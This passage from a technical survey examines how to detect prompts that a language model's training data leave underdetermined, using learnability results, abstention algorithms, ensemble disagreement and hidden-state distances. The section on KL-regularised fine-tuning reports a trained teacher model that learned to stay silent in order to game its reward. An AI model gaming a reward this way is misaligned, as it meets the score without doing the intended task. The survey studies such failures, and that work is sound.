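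Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ prompts of 200 tokens. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, also covers AUROC, and its impossibility result applies to finite sets. This result requires more than (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the detector can make between inputs. Even if d were 10⁵⁰, fewer than 10⁵⁴ prompts would be enough. The result also assumes that for any prompt, the class contains a detector that ranks that prompt as the most OOD.

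These theorems concern guarantees over all pairs, so they don't conflict with the AUROCs near 1.0 reported earlier for particular pairs. Fang and colleagues also show that when there are finitely many possible in-distribution datasets, detection is learnable exactly when, for each dataset, a single classifier can be nearly optimal both on that dataset and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. This condition specifies how much the possible OOD distributions must be restricted, and it is hard to meet for a web corpus, which overlaps with almost any text a user might type.

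### Abstaining with the test inputs in hand

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) get a positive result for arbitrary test inputs by letting the learner, an algorithm called Rejectron, see them without labels before it decides where to abstain. The training inputs come from a distribution P, with labels from an unknown function f in a class C of VC dimension d. The test inputs can come from any other distribution Q.

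1. Train a classifier h on the n labelled examples.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all inputs not yet rejected.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the accepted test inputs. The true function f is in C and agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong more often than that, f would be a classifier of the kind sought in step 2 and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Rejectron only has to find the hypothesis that disagrees most with h, not list them all. It can do this with an ordinary training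 procedure by giving the test inputs the opposite of h's labels.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner gives wrong answers on at most 2ε\* of inputs from Q and rejects at most ε\* of inputs from P, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

With d = 10, a million labelled examples, a million test inputs and δ = 0.01, the bound gives at most 6.8% errors and 3.4% rejections. If d were a billion, reducing ε\* to 5% would take about 10¹⁴ labelled examples and as many test inputs. Large networks often learn from far less data than such bounds require, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n).

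The guarantee directly limits rejections only on the training distribution P. The share of inputs rejected on the test distribution Q is at most the share rejected on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is 1 when the two don't overlap, so the bound then allows every input from Q to be rejected. A learner that rejected every unfamiliar input would satisfy the guarantee.

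The learner must see the test inputs as a batch. Otherwise an adversary who finds one error could repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when inputs arrive one at a time, as in Li, Littman and Walsh's setting. If 3 lies inside the interval and 5 outside, the adversary can ask about 4, then about a point in the remaining gap, and so on forever. A chatbot has to answer prompts as they come, although its operator could run a batch method over the day's logs to find suspicious groups of prompts.

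Two more assumptions fit text badly. The first is that the correct label depends only on the input. The right continuation of the news page dated 2031 also depends on whether the page is real or an exercise. The second is that f is in C. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of η on both distributions, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. For predicting the exact next token, η would be far higher because several words are often possible.

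### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) handles genuine randomness by comparing probabilities instead of single answers. The learner imitates a demonstrator, who for a language model would be whoever writes the text. It starts with a finite or countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, the learner does the following:

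1. Rank the models by their current weights, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …
2. Keep the nth model if wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + … + wₙ), where α is a small constant chosen in advance.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Sample an action with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The imitator keeps the second model, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.18, but drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2. If the first model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the lower probabilities for each word are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help with probability 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

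This rule separates disagreement between the models from uncertainty they share, which a single next-token distribution cannot do. If both models spread their probability over the same ten thousand words in the same way, the minima add up to 1 and the imitator never asks. If each model puts 0.95 on a different word and 0.05 on the other's, the minima add up to 0.1 and the imitator asks nine times out of ten.

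Let w be the prior weight of the true model, which the set must contain. The true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. Write qₜ for the probability of asking at step t and |A| for the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ qₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum over infinitely many steps is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. There is also a bound on the chance of events that the demonstrator would rarely or never cause, which holds if the true model stays among those kept and an action's consequences don't depend on who chose it.

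The bounds are extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹². Over 100 steps, the bound on a rare event's probability falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−360,000). An event with probability exactly zero under the demonstrator still keeps probability zero.

An imitator can do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, at least in a small example. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients by four yes-or-no features, with 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of her preferences and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, and the imitator asked on about 4% of those. With equal prior weights,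 the theorem's limit for this example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation included the true model in the set, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is infeasible in many realistic settings.

### What a Bayesian predictor does in a novel situation

An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the probabilities its hypotheses assign instead of taking the minimum. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects Solomonoff's predictor after an unprecedented event. That predictor's hypotheses are all computable models, and a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit of program length.

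For any hypothesis ν, we can construct a second hypothesis ν′ that matches ν until some unprecedented event E occurs and then behaves differently. If describing E and the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until E occurs, so data from before E cannot change this ratio. With Δ = 20, ν′ keeps at least about one millionth of the weight of ν, even if the demonstrator would never act that way.

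More training data help only because, as simple events occur, the remaining ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

Even a one-in-a-million behaviour matters when training searches for it. Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs, and penalise its KL divergence from the original model to keep its behaviour familiar. Switching to a behaviour with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, adds only 20 · ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats to the total divergence, and continuing it adds little more.

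Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, a language model, as both the predictor and the simulated student in a conversation. They trained a teacher to elicit positive replies, limiting its divergence to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. An automated judge preferred the original model's teacher 88.7% of the time. Even with 10 nats, most of the teacher's divergence came from moving towards silence. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps silent like this. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

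Averaging is a problem for detection because it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty that the minimum rule separates. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the minimum rule from the 2021 paper as the reference for fine-tuning. If the true model is among those kept, a policy's divergence from the demonstrator is no greater than its divergence from the minimum.

### The assumptions applied to language models

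If the truth is missing from the class, agreement among the hypotheses no longer implies a correct answer. If we remove Rule B from the "a" and "an" example and present the same words, "hour" eliminates A and "university" eliminates C. Only D remains, so the learner writes "an hotel" instead of abstaining. Li, Littman and Walsh left this case as an open problem. For text, the truth would be an exact model of everyone who writes, which a network of fixed size probably cannot represent. The class of all computable predictors may contain it, but Solomonoff's predictor, which combines them, is uncomputable.

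A rich class has the opposite problem. It includes predictors with arbitrary exceptions, like the one that fails only on "347 + 586 =", so a detector that required unanimity would almost always abstain. The constant α can exclude such predictors, because an exception takes extra bits to describe and so lowers a predictor's weight. Suppose that after training on a corpus the true model has a tenth of the total weight. Setting α to 0.001 then keeps it with probability 99%, while a predictor that differs from it by a 20-bit exception falls far below the threshold. Two comparably simple predictors that read a late date differently could both stay, as they should. But nobody knows how much weight the true model has. If it were one part in a billion, α would have to be smaller still, which would let the predictors with exceptions back in.

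Even rare disagreement adds up over a long output. If the imitator asks for help with probability 0.001 at each token, it will interrupt about 39% of 500-token answers.

The limit of |H| − 1 abstentions also requires someone to supply the correct answer after each abstention. During training the corpus supplies the next token, but in use the person asking usually doesn't know the answer, and nobody today can supply the contents of a research forum from 2050. Without feedback, the enumeration algorithm still never answers wrongly, provided that the true hypothesis is in the class. But the limit no longer holds, because no hypothesis is ever deleted and the same kind of prompt causes an abstention every time.

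Finally, nobody can list the hypotheses that fit a corpus of trillions of tokens. Rejectron avoids listing them, but with ε = 0.05 it could take up to 20 searches of the class, each equivalent to a full training run, and its proof assumes that every search finds the best classifier. Training a handful of models and checking whether they agree takes less compute. Cohen and colleagues think such an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

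## Disagreement among separately trained models

Comparing a handful of trained models only crudely approximates comparing all the hypotheses that fit a corpus, but it doesn't require a list of hypotheses or correct answers. If several models fit the training text about equally well but continue a prompt differently, the prompt meets the working definition of underdetermined. If they all continue it the same way, it may still be underdetermined, because a predictor outside the group might fit the text just as well and continue the prompt differently.

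### The computation

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) as the most common measure of disagreement in an ensemble. Computing it takes five steps.

1. Train S models on the same corpus with different seeds.
2. Run the prompt through each model and record its next-token distribution, q₁ to q_S.
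3. Average the distributions token by token to get q̄.
4. Compute the entropy of the average, H(q̄).
5. Subtract the average of the members' own entropies.

D = H(q̄) − (1/S) · Σ H(qₛ), where H(q) = −Σ q(v) · log q(v)

The entropy of the members' average distribution is high if the members are individually unsure or if they favour different tokens. Subtracting the average of their individual entropies leaves only the disagreement between them. The result is zero when all S members give the same distribution, and can't exceed log S.

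Suppose the text of the news page dated 2031 stops after the first word of its story, "The", and only "council" or "driverless" can come next. The table shows three possible ensembles of two models, listing the probability of "council" before that of "driverless".

| First member | Second member | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
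| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the first row, one member is a continuing-world predictor and the other is a fiction predictor, and the score is 0.37 nats. The score depends on what follows the prompt, so unlike perplexity, it doesn't average the date's effect over 200 tokens. The members might agree on the next token and diverge later, as they would here if the story had not yet reached "The". In that case, a detector would have to generate some text and compute the score at each position.

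In the second row, both members divide probability between the two words in the same way, so the score is zero, which is correct if either word could follow.

The method misses the case in the third row. Both members have become continuing-world predictors, perhaps because the architecture or the optimiser favours layout over dates. A fiction predictor would fit the corpus equally well, so the prompt is as underdetermined as before, but the ensemble contains no fiction predictor, and changing the seed may not produce one. In the experiment with the a-then-b language, Reizinger and colleagues got models to keep or break the rule by adding a term to the loss, not by changing the seed.

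### Agreement on a hedge

The zero in the second row could also arise because all the members lack the same fact and have learned the same hedge. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that training can produce this result.

In Young's example, each problem has a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For one kind of input, the label is a fair coin flip whatever the bit is, and for the other, the label matches the bit 90% of the time. The available data are all of the first kind, but the question is about the second. The entropy of the label in question is 0.325 nats if the bit is known and 0.693 nats if it isn't. The difference of 0.368 nats is epistemic uncertainty, since it comes entirely from not knowing the bit.

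If an ensemble represented this ignorance accurately, half its members would predict each value of the bit, as in the first row of the table. But if each member trains on many such problems, with a new hidden bit each time, its loss is lowest when it outputs 0.5. All the members learn to output 0.5, so their disagreement disappears. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

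This objection is serious if disagreement is meant to measure everything a model doesn't know. It matters less for finding underdetermined prompts, because in this setting the training data do settle the prediction at 0.5. Similarly, if a prompt is a letter that breaks off before the signature, a corpus with millions of letters determines how common each surname is, so well-trained members will agree on the probabilities. Someone who wants to know who wrote this particular letter can't tell from that agreement that the answer is uncertain, but the prompt lies within the training support. The page from 2031 is different because the corpus contains no pages like it, so training never penalises a member for predicting its contents too confidently.

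### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much of the members' error shows up as disagreement. The floor is the loss of a perfect predictor, and a model's loss above it is reducible. They then pool the members' predictions by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling them so that they add up to 1. The average reducible loss has two parts:

average member loss − floor = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − floor)

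The first term on the right is the geometric spread, which is the improvement from pooling. It can be computed from the members' predictions alone and is zero when they all agree. The second term is the error that remains after pooling, and comparing the members' predictions cannot reveal it.

Suppose the 2031 page was a writing exercise, so the true probabilities are 0.1 for "council" and 0.9 for "driverless". In the first row of the table, one member is right and the other has a reducible loss of 1.76 nats, so the average is 0.88. Pooling their predictions gives each word a probability of 0.5, which has a reducible loss of 0.37 nats. The difference, 0.51 nats, is visible as disagreement. In the third row, both members have a reducible loss of 1.76 nats, but none of it is visible because their predictions are the same. If the page had been real news, these two members would have been exactly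 right, and their disagreement would still have been zero.

Geometric spread and BALD differ somewhat (0.51 and 0.37 nats in the first row) but are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the spread because it is directly related to the loss, and they found similar trends with both.

They made 72 comparisons among public models. In 28 of them, the members differed only in their seeds. The others compared different releases, training recipes or architectures, with members of up to 671 billion parameters. They took the test text from an August 2026 web crawl to reduce overlap with the training data. The table shows some of the seed ensembles, with losses and spreads in nats per byte of text. The spreads are corrected for the small number of members.

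| Model family | Parameters | Average loss | Spread | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 76 million | 0.688 | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 1.3 billion | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

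More than 85% of the reducible loss was invisible in every case. The exact shares depend on the loss floor, which nobody knows. For this table, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set it at 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss any model they tested achieved on this text. The true floor can't be higher than that, and a lower one would make the visible shares even smaller.

Much of the invisible error may come from models that are too small to learn something the corpus determines, such as long addition, so an invisible share of 85% doesn't mean that an ensemble misses 85% of underdetermined prompts. Some of the visible error has the same cause, since two small models can make different mistakes on the same sum. Disagreement therefore suggests an underdetermined prompt only when the models are good enough to have learned what the corpus determines.

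### Larger models disagree less

Disagreement falls as models grow. Across the fitted families of public models, the spread was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size thus reduces the spread by 24% to 37%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded Pythia runs that fitted the test text noticeably worse than the others. Including them raised Pythia's exponent from 0.138 to 0.169, so the value depends on which runs count as fitting equally well.

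The invisible error fell faster than the spread in every family, so the visible share grew with size. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 13% to 33% across families. The visible share grows with size at every floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. The trend would reverse for the public families if the floor were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20.

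The experiment closest to OOD detection measured the spread on four specialised kinds of text: chess games, chemical formulas in SMILES notation, folk tunes in a text format, and proofs in the Lean programming language. The spread was higher on these than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times higher, but it still fell as models grew, roughly following a power law.

This is encouraging, but the averages are over 32 passages of each kind, whereas a detector has to classify a single prompt. The passages may also have had counterparts in the training data. A high average also doesn't show that the corpus does not determine the continuations. In the Pythia ensembles, disagreement shrank most slowly at positions where a separate model's prediction had high entropy, so these positions made up a growing share of it. A chess game has many such positions because several good moves are often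 available. In theory, the score excludes uncertainty that the members share, but in practice they estimate wide distributions imperfectly, and their estimates differ.

### Ranking individual predictions

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether spread identifies the positions where the members predict badly. Since the true next-token distribution is unknown, they measured error as the members' KL divergence from a stronger model's prediction. They then predicted this error from the spread, a single member's entropy, or a linear probe on that member's hidden state. The table gives R², the share of the variation in error that each method explained, for the largest models tested in each family. A negative value means the method did worse than always guessing the average error.

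| Members | Spread | Entropy of one member | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread did best in all four families, although entropy did better at every size among the small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves. The result supports comparing models instead of relying on one model's confidence, but about half to three quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

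The measured error also depends on which model stands in for the truth. For the Qwen pairs it was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as one of the members, and for Delphi it was a larger Delphi model. If all the models in a family treat late dates as a sign of fiction, the members will match the larger model and the measured error will be small. The 1,280 positions in each test came from ordinary web passages, and nobody had labeled any of them as underdetermined. The test shows that spread can help rank predictions on ordinary text by error, but not that it would flag a page from 2031.

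Each member of an ensemble also adds a full training run and another run on each prompt. Most ensembles of two or three models had a higher loss on ordinary text than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters, but many ensembles had a lower loss on the specialised texts.

### Sharing most of the training

One way to save money is to train a single model part of the way and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models, comparing each branched pair with a pair trained separately from the start. If the branches share a fraction f of their training, the share of the spread lost is approximately

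0.857 · f^0.445

Training two models as one for the first half of training and then branching loses about 63% of the spread between them, but saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train the pair. Even branching after 1% of training loses about 11% of the spread, and it saves almost no compute. Much of what the models later agree on seems to be determined early in training.

The formula summarises results for branch points between 0.5% and 62.5% of training, in models with at most 170 million parameters and one parent model at each size. It fails at f = 1, where the branches are identical, so the reduction in spread must be 100%, but the formula gives 86%.

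LoRA ensembles share even more, since their members differ only in the matrices added to one frozen model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA members from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint, and only 9% to 18% of the spread of separately trained models. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pretrained model has the same weakness. If pretraining has determined how the model interprets a late date, the members will probably all inherit that interpretation, as in the third row of the first table.

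Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead trained the members to disagree, by rewarding a branch for differing from its parent's predictions on the training text. With the largest reward, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former value, mostly because the members predicted worse. Their average loss rose enough to cancel 93% to 106% of the extra benefit from pooling.

That outcome is unsurprising, because the training text determines much of what should follow the contexts it contains. Rejectron seeks disagreement only on the new inputs, where models can disagree without fitting the training data any worse. For the 2031 page, this would mean training a second model that fits the corpus equally well but predicts a different continuation of the page. This method would find a fiction predictor if the optimiser could reach one, but it would require extra training for each batch of prompts.

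### Small models that imitate a large one

Many deployed systems already include small models that could serve as an ensemble. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large target model checks in one pass. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use several draft models and add the disagreement among them, computed with the BALD formula, to the KL divergence from their average prediction to the target's.

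The draft models are trained on separate portions of the data to keep them diverse. Another small model learns to imitate the average of many slightly altered copies of the target, and its prediction replaces the target's in the second quantity. In tests on school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and 3-billion-parameter drafts, the method reduced the error of the uncertainty estimates by up to 37% compared with other methods.

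The correct values in this test came from copies of the 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to its weights. The test therefore measures how well the drafts predict the effect of noise on one trained model. The noisy copies share all of the original's training, so there is no reason to expect them to include both a continuing-world predictor and a fiction predictor. The drafts also learn from the target's outputs, so they will tend to copy whichever reading the target has.

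The second quantity can also be high for an irrelevant reason, such as the drafts being too small to imitate the target well. For example, if the target gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but both drafts give 0.7 and 0.3, the drafts agree perfectly and the score is still 0.15 nats.

### What the training data leave free

Young has a second theorem, about models that the training data don't pin down. It concerns linear prediction, where a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. When there are more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes only the combinations of weights that affect the fit and leaves the rest at their random starting values. For an ensemble of such models, the variance of the predictions for an input x is

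α² · ‖P x‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P x is the part of x that lies in directions the training inputs never covered.

For example, suppose an input has two features and the only training example is (1, 0), with the answer 3. The first weight must be 3, and the second keeps its starting value. Every member predicts 15 for the input (5, 0), so the variance is zero. For (1, 1), the prediction is 3 plus the second weight, so the variance is α². For (1, 2), the variance is 4α².

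Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure. If the unknown true weights vary with scale τ, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². A developer can make the variance as large or small as they like by changing α. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula closely.

The objection shows that the size of a disagreement has no fixed meaning, so a threshold chosen for one training recipe can't be used for another. But a detector whose threshold is set on reference text only needs to rank prompts correctly, and α doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC because it multiplies every variance equally. The other factor, ‖P x‖², is zero exactly when the training data determine the prediction. So in the linear case, disagreement perfectly separates determined from underdetermined inputs for any α above zero.

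Language models aren't linear, and changing a neural network's starting weights can change what it learns, not just how much it disagrees with the others. As Young says, practical ensembles probably fall between the linear case and one where every member learns the same hedged answer.

The linear case also suggests a method that takes less compute. If we can find the free directions around one trained model, we don't need to train another. The local ensemble method finds small changes to a network's weights that hardly affect the training loss, and scores an input by how much those changes move its prediction. In the example above, changing the second weight leaves the training example's prediction at 3 but moves the prediction for (1, 1).

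In a linear model, moving along the free directions reaches every solution that fits the data, but a network may have other good solutions far from the one training reached. A fiction predictor could be one of them. The branching results give a reason to expect this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues draw the same lesson for methods that estimate uncertainty from variations around a single training solution, because models that share a long training history differ much less than models that share none.

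### Different models and repeated answers

Many models from other developers already exist, and they differ in more than their random seeds. Their next-token distributions are hard to compare when their tokenizers differ, and commercial providers may not release these distributions at all. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares complete answers instead.

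1. Sample several answers to the prompt from the model under test, and several from each of the other models.
2. Score each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract the average similarity among the tested model's own answers from 1. This is the variation within the model.
4. Subtract the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers from 1. This is the variation between models.
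5. Take the difference between the two, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

Repeated sampling from one model, often called self-consistency, stops at step 3. It measures how widely the model spreads its own probability. The table below assumes one other model and two possible answers with a similarity of 0. Each model's probabilities are those it gives the two answers.

| Tested model | Other model | Within | Between | Difference |
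|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Repeated sampling gives the first and third rows the same low score because the tested model is equally confident in both. It gives the highest score to the second row, where the models agree that either answer is possible. More samples would make these estimates more precise but would add no information about how a different model would answer.

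The last row shows a limitation of step 5. When the tested model divides its probability evenly, its answers are as similar to the other model's answers as they are to one another, so the difference is zero even though the two models differ. The measure mainly detects disagreement when the tested model is confident.

Hamidieh and colleagues also found cross-model disagreement useful when a model's own answers vary little. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different developers, on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within the model, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones.

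They also added the two kinds of uncertainty, which gives the variation between models from step 4. With two answers from each of the five models, this total separated wrong answers from right ones better than ten answers from one model did. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

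Hamidieh and colleagues measured how the error rate changes when a system declines to answer the questions with the highest scores. On this measure, cross-model disagreement alone (the difference from step 5) did worse than repeated sampling on seven of the ten tasks. The sum of the two scores did best on all ten.

Disagreement between answers is also a poor sign of error when many answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of an article can emphasise different facts, and the method counts them as disagreeing. The method worked best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. The same problem arises when models continue a news page, because even two continuing-world predictors would write different stories about bus fares. Subtracting the variation within the tested model removes some of this disagreement, but differences in style between developers' models would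 remain.

All these AUROCs are for detecting wrong answers, and a model can answer wrongly even when its training text settles the question. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data or biases may agree when they shouldn't. Web text makes up much of most corpora, so models from different companies may interpret late dates the same way, for the same reasons as models that differ only in their seeds. Models whose training data end in different years might well disagree about a page dated between those years, since only some of them were trained on real news from that time. That reason for disagreement doesn't apply to a page from 2031, because none of them was trained on news from that year.

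### Would unlimited data remove the signal?

Li and colleagues list ensembles among the fixes that don't address the basic problem with OOD detection. Training five cat-and-dog classifiers instead of one still doesn't teach any of them to recognise an airplane.

With unlimited training photographs of cats and dogs, every member of the ensemble would learn the correct probabilities for all the images that the training distribution can produce. No uncertainty would remain that more of these photographs could remove. Airplanes would still be OOD, so a measure of that kind of uncertainty can't also measure whether an input is OOD.

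The argument shows that disagreement can't detect every out-of-distribution prompt, because good models will agree on those whose continuations the training data determine, such as the repeated random letters. But if the aim is only to find underdetermined prompts, the models should agree in these cases. This narrower aim requires that models keep disagreeing on prompts whose continuations the data don't determine, and they may do so even with unlimited data.

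In Young's example of the hidden bit, the available data contain no information about the bit, so adding more of them leaves the two hypotheses about it equally weighted and the epistemic uncertainty at the query unchanged. One observation of the other kind of input would reduce that uncertainty. In a related example, more of the same data raised the uncertainty slightly, from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. Similarly, adding older text to the corpus would not resolve the uncertainty between the two predictors of the 2031 page.

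Few prompts are completely outside what a web corpus covers. Young covers this case by letting a small share η of the data come from the informative kind of input. The uncertainty then vanishes with unlimited data, but the amount of data required grows as 1/η. If labels match the bit 90% of the time, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains until there are about 0.78/η observations. If we treat each document as one observation, a corpus of ten billion documents leaves at least a quarter of the uncertainty about anything that only one document in 13 billion is informative about.

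These results concern all the hypotheses that fit the data, but an ensemble contains only the ones that training finds. Every member might label the airplane a dog because of some feature it shares with dogs, even though other classifiers that fit all the photographs would label it a cat. More photographs of cats and dogs would not correct this.

More training data does not quickly eliminate disagreement on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models of fixed size on increasing amounts of text, and ensemble disagreement on held-out text changed little beyond about 25 bytes per parameter. A detector based on disagreement therefore has to pick out underdetermined prompts even though the models also disagree about ordinary ones.

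## Distance from the training data in representation space

Training several models to compare them takes a lot of compute. Another family of detectors uses only one trained model and compares its hidden states for a prompt with its hidden states for reference texts. A hidden state is the vector that a Transformer layer computes for a token. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar hidden states. If a prompt's hidden states are far from those of all the reference texts, the model may never have learned to handle prompts of that kind.

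### The computation

The usual pipeline has five steps.

1. Choose a layer. A common choice is the last one, whose hidden states the model converts into next-token probabilities.
2. Run each reference text through the model and average its hidden states over the tokens. This step, called pooling, gives one vector per text.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to these vectors. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
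4. Pool the prompt's hidden states in the same way to get a vector z.
5. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to μ, and flag the prompt if it is above a threshold.

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The inverse of the covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference texts vary little. Suppose that the vectors have just two features, one for how much a text is laid out like a novel (x) and one for how late its dates are (y). Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and because only novels have late dates in this corpus, their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

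MD = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

A novel set in the future might lie at (2, 2) and the news page dated 2031 at (−2, 2). Both are 2.83 units from the mean in a straight line, but the novel has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.2 and the news page has one of 80. The page's distance is large because the reference texts almost never combine its features, although each is ordinary on its own. Perplexity provided no comparable way to pick out the combination, so Mahalanobis distance has some promise for this prompt.

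Accounting for covariance can greatly improve detection on real text. When Ganguly and colleagues compared the vectors of 10,000 harmless texts and 2,000 toxic ones, straight-line distance had an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance 0.944.

Half the Mahalanobis distance equals the negative log-likelihood of z under the fitted Gaussian, apart from a constant, so the method is another likelihood detector, applied to hidden states instead of words. It has the same problem with typicality. The average distance of the reference vectors equals the number of features, but a prompt at the centre would get the best possible score, zero. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all of 10,000 harmless prompts lay in a thin shell around their mean, as expected in theory for 1,024 features.

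### Subtracting the distance to a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of background text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, each with mean zero in both the reference texts and the background web text. The first tracks punctuation and has variance 1 in both. The second tracks subject matter and has variance 1 in the reference texts but 25 in the background. A prompt with unusual punctuation, at (4, 0), and a prompt with an unusual subject, at (0, 4), both have a Mahalanobis distance of 16 from the reference texts. Their distances from the background are 16 and 0.64. Subtracting these gives relative distances of 0 and 15.4, so only the prompt with the unusual subject still has a high score.

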